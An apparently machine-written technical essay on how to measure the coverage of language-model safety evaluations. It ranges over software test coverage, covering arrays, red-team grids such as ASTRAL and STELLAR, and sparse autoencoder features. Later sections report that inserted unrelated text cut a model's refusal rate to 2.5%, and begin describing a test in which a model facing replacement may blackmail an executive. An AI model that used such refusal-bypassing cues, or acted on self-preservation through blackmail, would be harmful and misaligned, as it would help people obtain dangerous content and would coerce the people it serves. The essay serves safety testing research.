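# Measuring the coverage of safety evaluations by a model's internal features

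## What test coverage means and what there is to cover

Test coverage is the share of a fixed list of items that a set of tests exercises. In ordinary software, the items are usually lines of code or the outcomes of decisions in the code. Developers of language models also test for safety, for example by checking whether a model gives harmful answers or refuses harmless requests. They usually judge the completeness of these tests against a scenario grid, which is a human-made list of factors (such as category of harm and style of writing) and the values each factor can take. The test suite counts as complete when it has at least one test for every combination of values.

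A model may also react to a property of the prompt that is missing from the grid, so some researchers count units inside the model instead. These units can be single neurons, directions in the model's activation space, or features that a second network has learned to pick out. The logic comes from software testing, where people have debated the value of coverage for half a century.

### Coverage of ordinary code

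Testers keep a list because nobody can try every input. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical inputs. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal bugs but cannot prove that there are none. A language model has far more possible inputs than the circuit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 different prompts of only 20 tokens.

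Dijkstra concluded that people must look at the structure of a mechanism instead of treating it as a black box, and he wanted programmers to use that structure to prove their programs correct. Testers at first hoped for a guarantee nearly as strong. According to *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), Goodenough and Gerhart looked in the 1970s for a rule for tests that would guarantee that a program which passed them had no errors. Researchers soon found that no computable rule could meet their requirements, and the field turned to practical approximations, of which statement coverage and branch coverage are the best known.

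A short program that sets a museum's admission price can serve as the model case:

```
price = 20
if age < 12:
    price = 10
if member:
    price = price - 12
return price
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur in at least one test. This program has two decisions and so four outcomes. A first test, with an eight-year-old who is not a member, executes five of the six lines and produces two of the four outcomes. A second test, with an adult member, executes the remaining line and produces the other two outcomes. Both coverage scores are now 100%, and both prices, 10 and 8, look sensible.

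Criteria of this type share one form. Let *I* be the list of items and *c(t)* the items that test *t* exercises. The coverage of a test suite *T* is then

$$C(T) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{t \in T} c(t)\right|}{|I|}$$

Adding a test can enlarge the union in the numerator but never shrink it, so coverage cannot fall as the suite grows. A union has no order, so the order of the tests doesn't matter. The score cannot exceed 1, so the tester can stop at full coverage or at a threshold chosen in advance. Zhu and Hall built a set of axioms around these ideas. An empty suite scores 0, the suite of all possible inputs scores 1, and a given test adds less the more testing has come before it. In the museum program, the test of a child who is a member illustrates the last point. It covers two outcomes on its own, adds one after the first test, and adds none after both. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage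 for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) sets the same requirements for neural networks, that coverage never falls, does not depend on the order of tests, and has a known maximum.

The maximum score is of little use if no test suite can reach it. Lists of things to cover often contain items that no input can exercise, such as a line of code behind a condition that is never true. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elaine Weyuker studied a criterion that lists paths from where a variable gets its value to where the program uses it. On average, 49% of the paths in one group of programs and 56% in another were impossible to execute. A suite that scores 50% might therefore be poor, or it might cover nearly every path that can be executed.

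### Coverage, diversity and faults

The museum program wrongly charges a child who is a member minus 2. One test suite has full branch coverage but misses this fault. The test that exposes it covers only 50% of the branches, and adding it to the suite would not increase the suite's branch coverage.

Diversity, unlike coverage, measures how much the tests differ from one another, so it doesn't require a list of items to cover. A hundred visitors aged 12 to 111, none of them members, are a hundred different tests, but they produce only two of the four outcomes. Kim and colleagues argue that both distinctions also apply to neural networks.

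Researchers dispute how closely coverage tracks the ability to find faults in real programs. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) randomly sampled the developers' tests for five Java systems of up to 724,000 lines to make 31,000 test suites. They planted small artificial faults in the programs and counted how many each suite detected. Suites with higher coverage mostly detected more, but they also tended to contain more tests. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, the rank correlation between coverage and fault detection was at least 0.80 across all suites but fell to essentially zero among suites of equal size. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected parts of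 a program but is a bad target.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to this way of holding size constant. Developers do not draw a fixed number of tests at random. They write tests to exercise behaviour, and the size of the suite is a by-product. There is a statistical trap as well when the outcome is whether a suite detects one particular fault. If nearly all suites of a given size detect it, or nearly none do, there is hardly any variation left to correlate with anything. With suites a tenth the size of the whole pool of tests, 15% of the faults had a highest possible correlation below 0.1. (The trap applies less directly to the 2014 study, which scored each suite on thousands of artificial faults at once.)

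Chen and colleagues ran a different comparison on 231 real faults. They added tests one at a time, keeping only those that raised coverage, and compared the result with the same number of tests picked at random. The tests that raised coverage found the faults more often. But when they took suites that could detect a fault and removed tests while keeping full coverage, many of the smaller suites no longer detected it. Coverage therefore seems to be a better guide than chance for choosing the next test, but a full score seems to be weak evidence that the suite is good.

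The gaps a coverage criterion can reveal also depend on where its list of items comes from. Zhu and colleagues distinguish criteria based on the specification (what the program is supposed to do) from criteria based on the program itself. Suppose the museum meant to charge visitors over 65 less and the programmer forgot. No line of code mentions 65, so branch coverage can be perfect while the rule is missing. Only a list drawn from the museum's price rules would expose the gap. Now suppose the programmer left in a line that lets everyone aged 99 in for free. No price rule mentions it, so a tester who works through the rules will probably never try 99, but branch coverage would show that no test had taken that branch.

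A scenario grid is a list of the first kind, because it comes from people's ideas of what a safety test should vary. A cue that nobody thought of is like the stray line about age 99. To find such a cue in the same way, a tester would need something to count inside the model.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model has no branches of this sort to count. It passes each token of the prompt through a stack of layers, and at each layer the token has a vector, often thousands of numbers long, called an activation. Each position in that vector is a neuron, whose own activation is a single number. Because every neuron has some value on every prompt, a neuron is usually counted as covered only if its activation passes a threshold on at least one test.

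The larger difficulty is that most neurons do not stand for one thing. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that fire on both poetry and dice. It also cites work in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. The explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

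The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space. A direction is a vector that usually involves many neurons. Projecting an activation onto a concept's direction measures how strongly that concept is present. If the direction has length 1, this means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

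A layer with two neurons can represent three concepts, for example with the directions (0.5, 0.87) for poetry, (0.5, −0.87) for dice and (−1, 0) for bridges. These are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. A text about dice gives the activation (0.5, −0.87), whose projection is 1 on the dice direction and −0.5 on each of the other two. If the next step of the network sets negative values to zero, only dice remains. But the first neuron has the same value, 0.5, for poetry and for dice, so a tester who looks only at that neuron cannot tell them apart. The concepts can also interfere with each other. A text about both poetry and dice gives (1, 0), whose projection on each of those two directions is 0.5 instead of 1. This interference does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

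*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a layer can contain both mixed neurons and neurons dedicated to a single concept, and that the dedicated ones may represent the most frequent or important concepts. Rare concepts are then more likely to share neurons, which makes unusual cues harder to find.

A tester who already has a concept in mind can look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of finding many directions without naming any concept beforehand. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two steps. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a much longer vector with one number *f_i* for each item of a learned list, and sets negative values to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation by adding up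 the direction *d_i* of each item, multiplied by its number:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights *w_i*, the directions *d_i* and the offsets *b_i* and *b* so as to make the following quantity small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many items at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the autoencoder could reproduce activations well but still leave the concepts mixed together. The penalty makes training favour a few items per token, each of which has to account for a good part of the activation. These items are the features, and the whole list is the feature dictionary.

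Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at Anthropic for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature in the largest dictionary activates most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

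Features come out of training without names. Shu and colleagues explain that the simplest way to label one is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and summarise what they have in common. The label is a guess from examples, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees a feature will make sense to people. Still, a dictionary gives a tester a finite list of features taken from the model. Feature coverage is the share of those features that are active on at least one test. Outside researchers can compute it for Gemma 3 because Google has published SAEs for the whole family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes this collection, called Gemma Scope 2.

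### A full grid with a hidden cue

Consider a small safety test whose grid has two factors: whether the request is harmful or harmless, and whether it is in English or French. Each of the four cells has 25 prompts. The harmful requests happen to come from a collection in the style of an exam, with a numbered question and a line for marks, while the harmless ones come from chat logs.

| Request | Language | Layout (not in the grid) | Model's response |
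|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | English | Exam question | Refuses |
| Harmful | French | Exam question | Refuses |
| Harmless | English | Chat | Answers |
| Harmless | French | Chat | Answers |

All four cells are full, so coverage of the grid is 100%, and the model has made no mistakes. But a model that refuses harmful requests would produce the same table as a model that refuses anything resembling an exam. The second model would help anyone who asked for something dangerous in a casual tone, and would refuse to help a student with a chemistry worksheet. Adding more prompts to the same cells would not distinguish the two models, and neither would adding a third factor, such as prompt length, as long as harm and layout went together. Layout is a spurious cue here, a property that can change the model's behaviour but is unrelated to what the test is meant to measure.

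A tester could add layout to the grid, but only if they thought of it. The grid would then have eight cells, and the existing prompts would fill four of them, so coverage would drop to 50% even though the tests hadn't changed. Testing the empty cells (harmful chats and harmless exam questions) would settle the matter.

If the model does react to layout, though, its activations must differ somewhere between exam questions and chats, because the prompt can affect the answer only through them. That difference exists even if nobody has listed layout, so neurons, directions or features might reveal what the grid leaves out.

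## Covering arrays, from scenario grids to learned factors

Adding layout to the exam example doubles the grid from four cells to eight, and each further yes/no factor doubles it again. Ten such factors give 1,024 cells and twenty give more than a million. A covering array uses the same factors but doesn't require a test in every cell. It is a table of tests, one per row, in which, for any *t* factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. The number *t* is called the array's strength, and testing at strength two is also called pairwise testing.

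### The smallest useful array

Suppose the three factors are whether a request is harmful, whether it is in French and whether it is long. The full grid has eight cells, but four tests are enough for strength two:

| Test | Harmful | French | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11. The three pairs of factors have four combinations each, twelve in total. Each test covers three combinations, so the four tests cover all twelve without repeats, while three tests could cover at most nine. If the model wrongly helps with harmful requests in French, test 4 will expose the fault. If it does so only when the request is also long, none of the four tests will expose it, because the row 111 is absent.

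A test suite that is not a complete array can still get a score. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the *t*-way coverage of a data set *D* as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where *D^t* is the set of *t*-way value combinations that appear in *D*, and *U^t* is the set of all valid ones. The first three tests in the table have a 2-way coverage of 9/12, or 75%.

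A covering array only has to cover valid combinations, because some combinations cannot occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which make 36 configurations. One rule about which network works with a certain browser under Linux excludes two of them, leaving 34. Nine tests cover every valid pair of settings.

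### Why pairs might be enough

The case for covering arrays is based on records of real failures. Between 1999 and 2004, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied how many factors it took to trigger each failure. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reports that most failures took one or two factors, progressively fewer took three or more, and no one had found a failure that needed more than six. NIST named this pattern the interaction rule. According to Qin and colleagues, the studies found that pairwise tests could detect over 70% of faults and 3-way tests about 90%.

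Covering arrays can make test suites much smaller. Kuhn and colleagues describe a test suite for a video coding standard that originally contained 1,000,182 coding units. A 3-way covering array plus two extra tests gave better coverage with 13,712 units. Partial coverage scores also appear to be informative. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations covered was a valid predictor of how well a suite detected faults, though the suite's properties could strongly affect how well such measures worked.

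According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, testing all *t*-way combinations is in a sense equivalent to exhaustive testing if every failure involves at most *t* factors. This guarantee only helps if those factors are among the ones being tested. If layout goes together with harm, as in the exam example, the four-test array is still complete but contains no harmful chat, so it can miss a fault that depends only on layout and harm.

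Adding layout as a fourth yes/no factor would require only one more test, making five in total, for instance 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110.

The guarantee also assumes that a combination that triggers a fault will do so every time it is tested. Cody and colleagues note that faults in machine learning systems may not be reproducible, so one test per combination can be too few. This applies to language models, which often give different answers to the same prompt.

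### Grids for language models

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) built a safety grid of 420 cells from 14 categories of harm (such as animal abuse, self-harm and terrorism), six writing styles (such as slang, misspellings and role-play) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert and presenting a false fact). GPT-3.5 wrote three prompts for each cell, 1,260 in all, and also classified the tested model's answers as safe or unsafe. In a trial on 353 unsafe and 353 safe answers, it caught about 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged about 2% of the safe ones.

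ASTRAL can use covering arrays, but its experiments used every combination in the grid. A pairwise array would need only 84 prompts, one for each combination of category and style. If we number the categories *i* from 0 to 13, the styles *j* from 0 to 5 and the techniques from 0 to 4, we can build the array by assigning technique (*i* + *j*) mod 5 to category *i* and style *j*. Each category is then paired with all five techniques across its six styles, and each style is paired with all five across the 14 categories.

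Seven models gave 1,126 unsafe answers to 8,820 prompts from the most complete version of ASTRAL, a rate of about 13%. As a baseline, Ugarte and colleagues used 1,260 prompts from BeaverTails, an existing collection, with 90 for each category. On five of the seven models, at least two of the three versions of ASTRAL led to more than twice as many unsafe answers as the baseline. The best version led to 22% more on Llama 3 and 31% more on Vicuna.

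It is hard to credit the grid with this gain, because how the generator filled the cells mattered a great deal. For each category, it had 20 example prompts that had already drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5. Its most complete version could also search recent news, which raised Llama 2's failures from 21 to 54 with the same grid. Showing the generator examples of the styles and techniques raised Mistral's failures from 267 to 368.

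The factors also differed in usefulness. Role-play was the most effective style on five of the seven models, but no persuasion technique stood out, even though including these techniques made the grid five times larger. A property outside the grid may matter more. Ugarte and colleagues criticise an older dataset for mentioning fentanyl, the leading cause of drug deaths, only once in 839 entries about drugs, but their own grid does not include the substance as a factor. A suite could therefore fill all 420 cells without mentioning fentanyl.

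A full grid soon becomes impractical as factors are added. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) give the example of eight factors with five values each, or about 390,000 combinations. Testing them all at five seconds each would take more than 20 days. Their safety study had eight factors and 5,600 combinations, which would take nearly eight hours at that speed, but each run was limited to two hours. A second study, of an in-car assistant that finds restaurants and other venues, had 13 factors and 11,664,000 combinations.

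STELLAR searches for failures instead of aiming for coverage. It starts with 20 random combinations of values, and a language model writes a prompt for each. A judge scores the answers from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). STELLAR keeps the combinations with the lowest scores, mixes and alters them to make new ones, and repeats until time runs out.

Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with ASTRAL, random combinations and a 4-way combinatorial method on six models. The share of STELLAR's prompts that produced failures ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B. On average, its failure rate was 2.2 times that of the best alternative. ASTRAL beat both the random and the 4-way method on only two models. On the others, the three performed about equally well, which Sorokin and colleagues take as a sign that coverage gave little useful guidance.

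Counting failures is a somewhat unfair test of a covering array, which is designed to reach each combination at least once. Its advantage over random choice is greatest when a fault needs a rare combination, and failures were common here. But Sorokin and colleagues also sorted the failures into clusters and measured how many clusters each method reached, which is closer to the purpose of coverage. The 4-way method reached 88% to 96% of the clusters, depending on the model, and never did better than random choice. STELLAR found more failures but reached fewer clusters than random choice on four of the six models, so its failures were often less varied.

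### What a pairwise suite misses

Only running the full grid shows exactly what a small suite misses. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test*, a study of the robustness of models that answer questions about images. They altered the image in one of five ways (such as blur or added noise) and the question in one of five ways (such as typing errors or irregular spacing), each at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question. They collected 2.6 million answers from four models on 1,500 questions, including the unaltered and singly altered versions.

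They then looked at questions that a model answered correctly both in the original form and after every single alteration. For Qwen2.5-VL, 28.7% of these questions failed under at least one combined alteration, and for Qwen3-VL, 25.8% did. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations failed. To see how many of the vulnerable questions a small budget would find, Wan and Wang compared several ways of choosing 25 combinations:

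| Choice of 25 combinations | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The arrays treated the type and strength of each alteration as four factors. Covering every combination of values for any two factors (strength two) takes at least 25 tests. The arrays did better than chance, but simply trying the strongest alterations first beat even the best of the 64 arrays that Wan and Wang built, on every model.

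The reason is that many failures depended on all four factors at once. In one case, slight blur combined with a moderate number of look-alike characters (such as 0 for o) changed a correct answer of "Black" to "Brown". Each alteration was harmless on its own, and so were all 25 combinations at maximum strength. An array of strength four would contain all 400 combinations, so it would not reduce the number of tests. The interaction rule, which comes from conventional software, is a poor guide for a neural network in this case.

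Simple tests can still predict a model's average accuracy. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on the results of tests with one or two alterations. On five tasks with images or text, the small model predicted accuracy under three or four alterations with an aggregate error of less than 7% and saved 60–80% of the computation. This is compatible with Wan and Wang's result, because average accuracy can be easy to predict even when it is unclear which questions the tested model will fail.

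### Combinations of neurons

In all these designs, people wrote the list of factors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) took the factors from the network instead in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*. In their method, DeepCT, each neuron is a factor that is on if its output is greater than zero and off otherwise. They proposed two main scores for a layer. Sparse coverage is the share of groups of *t* neurons for which every on/off pattern has appeared. Dense coverage is the share of on/off patterns, counted across all groups, that have appeared, which is the *t*-way coverage defined above.

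Their example has four neurons and four inputs, which produce the patterns 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. Four of the six pairs of neurons show all four on-off combinations, so sparse coverage is 4/6, or 67%. The other two pairs, the first and third neurons and the second and fourth, always agree, so each shows only two combinations. Dense coverage is therefore 20/24, or 83%. Every neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, so a score for single neurons would be perfect. The pair scores are lower because some neurons always moved together, as harm and layout did in the exam example.

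Ma and colleagues tested DeepCT on two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each missing pattern, a solver searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce it. An image counted as a fault if the network misclassified it after a small change to its pixels. After the solver had worked through all five hidden layers of the larger network, sparse coverage was 97.8% and dense coverage was 99.2%. The solver had generated 13,351 test images by then, and the network misclassified about 10% of them.

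Random changes to the same images found no faults in this network, but the comparison favored the solver. Ma and colleagues started with 1,000 images, removed the 266 for which random changes could cause an error in one of the networks, and drew 50 of the remaining 734 for the main experiment. The solver also searched for small changes that would alter the network's internal state, and that search could find errors even if complete coverage did not itself help.

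*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls it an open question whether DeepCT would work on large, complex networks, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) still notes that DeepCT requires a lot of computation. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion groups of three. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) tried a related criterion, pairwise coverage within groups of two neurons from one layer and one neuron from the next. Ten random inputs covered 8.9%, and 550 inputs chosen to raise coverage reached only 31%.

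Cody and colleagues recount a deeper objection from Li and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that natural inputs produce only a tiny part of the possible internal patterns and that most of the rest belong to adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. If so, a tester who pursues full coverage would work mostly on artificial inputs. In initial experiments with natural inputs, Li and colleagues also found no correlation between coverage and the number of errors.

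*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) makes a similar point about invalid inputs, such as images that no longer show anything the network should recognise. In ordinary software, invalid inputs mostly run the code that checks for errors. A neural network has no separate part that handles them, so they can raise the coverage of the same neurons that process valid inputs, and a test suite with higher coverage may therefore be worse.

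### Factors from a generative model

One response was to learn the factors from realistic inputs. A variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks, can do this. The encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the input from them. Training also pushes the latent variables towards a standard bell curve, so a tester knows how common each value should be. The tester can then treat each variable as a factor and divide its range into sections of equal probability, which become the factor's values.

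*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) proposed counting combinations of such sections. With ten latent variables of five sections each, full coverage would require 5^10 combinations, nearly 10 million. Pairwise coverage requires only 1,125 (45 pairs of variables times 25 combinations per pair), and each test covers 45 of them.

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) developed this idea into a complete method. A detector first removes inputs that look unlike the training data. The encoder converts the remaining inputs into latent variables, and the method counts the *t*-way combinations of those variables' sections. It also estimates which regions are realistic enough to count. In a bell curve with many dimensions, nearly all points lie at a similar distance from the centre, so a point with every variable close to zero is extremely improbable. Leaving out such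 regions addresses the problem that no test suite can reach the maximum score.

Dola and colleagues illustrate learned factors with dSprites, a dataset of 4,096-pixel black-and-white images of simple shapes. Five of an autoencoder's six latent variables appear to correspond to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth did not vary with the image, so a tester could ignore it. This was an easy case because the designers of dSprites built the images from these five factors. For most data, nobody knows the factors in advance, and there is no accurate way to identify or even count those an autoencoder has learned.

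In experiments on three image datasets, Dola and colleagues found that test suites with higher coverage also contained more inputs that revealed faults. Their measure was more sensitive to differences between test suites than neuron-based measures were. The correlation between coverage and faults may partly reflect suite size, as it did in the Java study by Inozemtseva and Holmes.

The method has two limitations for unlisted cues. First, *TEASMA* (2023) explains that the latent variables are meaningful only for inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data. The detector could therefore discard an input whose strange layout or unusual string of characters would trigger a fault. Second, the autoencoder is trained without using the model under test. It learns how inputs differ from one another, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns from the tested model's activations. Input Distribution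 Coverage could therefore show that a suite lacks variety in layout without showing whether the model reacts to layout.

A generative model lets a tester choose a value for every latent variable and use the decoder to produce the corresponding image. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses this to generate tests directly from a covering array over the latent variables. Dola reports in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* that the tests reached 100% coverage.

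### Comparing two data sets

Coverage can also compare two data sets with each other, without reference to every conceivable combination. The *t*-way set-difference combinatorial coverage of a data set *A* relative to a data set *B* is

$$SDCC^t(A, B) = \frac{|A^t \setminus B^t|}{|A^t|}$$

This is the share of combinations in *A* that do not appear in *B*. It ranges from 0, when *B* contains all of them, to 1, when *B* contains none. Both data sets can consist of natural inputs, so the calculation need not include artificial combinations.

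Cody and colleagues tried the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright images and tested it on rotated ones. Their four factors were the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, the average brightness of the image, and the image's position on a map with 25 regions. They made the map from the latent variables of an ordinary autoencoder. The results at strength two were as follows:

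| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright combinations missing from rotated images | Rotated combinations missing from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

As accuracy fell, the share of upright combinations missing from the rotated images rose at every step. The opposite comparison, which counts combinations found only in the rotated images, showed no steady trend, but it did help to find difficult images. At 45°, the network recognised 49% of the images whose combinations had all appeared in the upright data, but only 18% of those with at least one new combination.

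Cody and colleagues present these results as a refutation of Li and colleagues' claim that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs. This goes too far, because the original claim was about patterns of neurons inside the tested network, and none of the four factors comes from there. The table also compares only seven angles, and accuracy and coverage may both simply depend on the angle. The most useful finding for the problem of unlisted cues came from an earlier trial, which used only the three factors chosen by people and found no correlation. Those factors were sensible, but they failed to capture the rotation, because the loop and the brightness hardly change when a digit turns.

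In a follow-up, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tested whether better learned factors would make the measure more reliable. They used metric learning, which finds new coordinates for the data that place items of different classes further apart. Each new coordinate became a factor, divided into five values. For six public data sets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer, they trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits of the data. They then counted the training combinations missing from the correctly classified test items and those missing from the misclassified ones. A large gap between the two counts would mean that coverage can help anticipate errors.

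Six data sets and three strengths (two, three and four) gave 18 comparisons. The learned factors produced a larger gap than the original ones in 10 cases, made no significant difference in 5, and did worse in 3, all on the rice data set. These figures somewhat favor the learned factors, because Cody and Freeman tried three metric-learning methods and counted the best in each case. They also used all the data, including the test items, to learn the coordinates.

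The gap may partly reflect the different sizes of the correctly and incorrectly classified groups. The breast cancer data has 569 items, so a test set of one fifth has about 114. A classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 105 of these right and 9 wrong. Even if errors were random, the 9 items would contain fewer of the training combinations than the 105. The group sizes are the same for the original and the learned factors, but factors that spread the data over more combinations could widen the gap without predicting errors better.

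### Eighteen tests for 16,384 features

The features of a sparse autoencoder would make a much longer list of factors. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, each feature would be a factor with two values, active or inactive on a given test. There are about 134 million pairs of features, each with four combinations of values, which makes about 537 million combinations to cover. If a tester could set each feature at will, 18 tests would be enough to cover them all.

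The construction for *N* tests is short. Leave every factor off in the first test. Then switch each factor on in exactly half of *N* (rounded up) of the remaining *N* − 1 tests, and choose a different set of tests for every factor. Now take any two factors:

- Both are off in the first test.
- Their sets are different but equally large, so each factor is on in some test where the other is off.
- The two sets together have at least *N* members, but there are only *N* − 1 tests to choose from. They must overlap, so both factors are on in at least one test.

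All four combinations are therefore present, and the only limit on the number of factors is the number of different sets:

$$k_{\max} = \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

With four tests, this construction covers three factors and reproduces the table at the start of this section. Six tests can cover 10 factors, 17 can cover 11,440 and 18 can cover 24,310. Mathematicians have proved that no other design can cover more factors with the same number of tests, so 16,384 features need at least 18 tests.

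Testers cannot control the features of a real prompt this precisely, because they choose words, and each word can affect many features at once. Numbering the lines of a French request might activate features for lists, school exercises and formal French, whether or not the array includes them. The decoder in CIT4DNN turns a chosen combination of latent variables into an image, but there is no equally direct way to turn a chosen pattern of 16,384 features into a readable prompt.

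The array would also require prompts that activate far too many features. Each feature is on in 9 of the 18 tests, so the prompts after the first would have to activate about 8,700 features on average. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, although a long prompt can activate more in total. If no test could activate more than 300 of the 16,384 features, each test would cover at most 44,850 pairs with both features on. Covering every such pair would take at least 2,993 tests, even if the tester could choose the 300 features freely.

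Many combinations may also be impossible. If one feature responds to all French text and another only to French recipes, a prompt is unlikely to activate the second without the first. In the example with browsers and operating systems, a written rule identified the two invalid configurations. Nobody has such rules for a language model's features, so the correct denominator for pairwise coverage is unknown. A missing pair may be a gap in the tests or a combination that no text can produce. The problem is easier to manage for a small set of safety-related directions, since 20 directions form only 190 pairs and a person could examine each missing combination.

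## Spurious cues that changed the results of safety tests

The exam layout that coincided with harmful requests was a made-up example. To show that real safety tests have the same weakness, we must change something incidental while keeping every listed factor fixed, and show that the safety result changes. We also need a control, because almost any edit to a prompt can change a language model's answers a little.

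### Sentence patterns

Some subjects tend to appear in training data in a particular style of writing, so a model may learn to respond to the style instead of the subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place belongs to, and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed order of parts of speech. They chose vague wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" to link a place to its country, so that the words gave no hint that the subject was geography. They trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 such examples.

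The 7-billion-parameter version completed 92% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 51% in a pattern from another type of fact. For the 13-billion version, accuracy fell from 94% to 40%. Unfamiliar wording explains only part of the drop, since the two models still got 75% and 84% right when the sentence was an ordinary paraphrase. Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. Random words in the same pattern reduced accuracy to 22% and 13%, so the pattern alone was not enough.

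Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained this way. When OLMo-2-7B judged whether short texts were positive or negative, its accuracy was 85% with some sentence patterns and 48% with others. This comparison is partly circular, because they had sorted the patterns by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording and then tested it on close variants. They found similar gaps for GPT-4o but call those results speculative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what data it was trained on.

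The experiment closest to a safety test used 1,000 harmful requests, of which OLMo-2-7B refused 40%. Shaib and colleagues then added short, unrelated passages that used sentence patterns from other training tasks. Of the 20 versions they tried, 11 lowered the refusal rate, to as little as 2.5%, and 9 raised it, to as much as 78.5%. A grid of harm categories and writing styles would put all of these prompts in the same cells as the originals.

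It is less clear that sentence structure caused the changes. The original passage lowered the refusal rate to 2.5%, but the rate went back up to 36% with a version that kept the grammar and replaced the words with synonyms, and to 35% with a paraphrase that changed the grammar too. The exact words therefore seem to have mattered more than the grammar. The experiment also didn't test neutral text of the same length. It shows that irrelevant text can greatly change a refusal rate, but not which property of the text causes the change.

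### Two passages in a blackmail scenario

Tests of AI agents have much longer prompts, with many more details that nobody varies. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a test that Anthropic published in 2025, a model manages email at a fictional company. The emails show that an executive plans to replace the model that day and is having an affair. The test measures how often the model tries to blackmail him.

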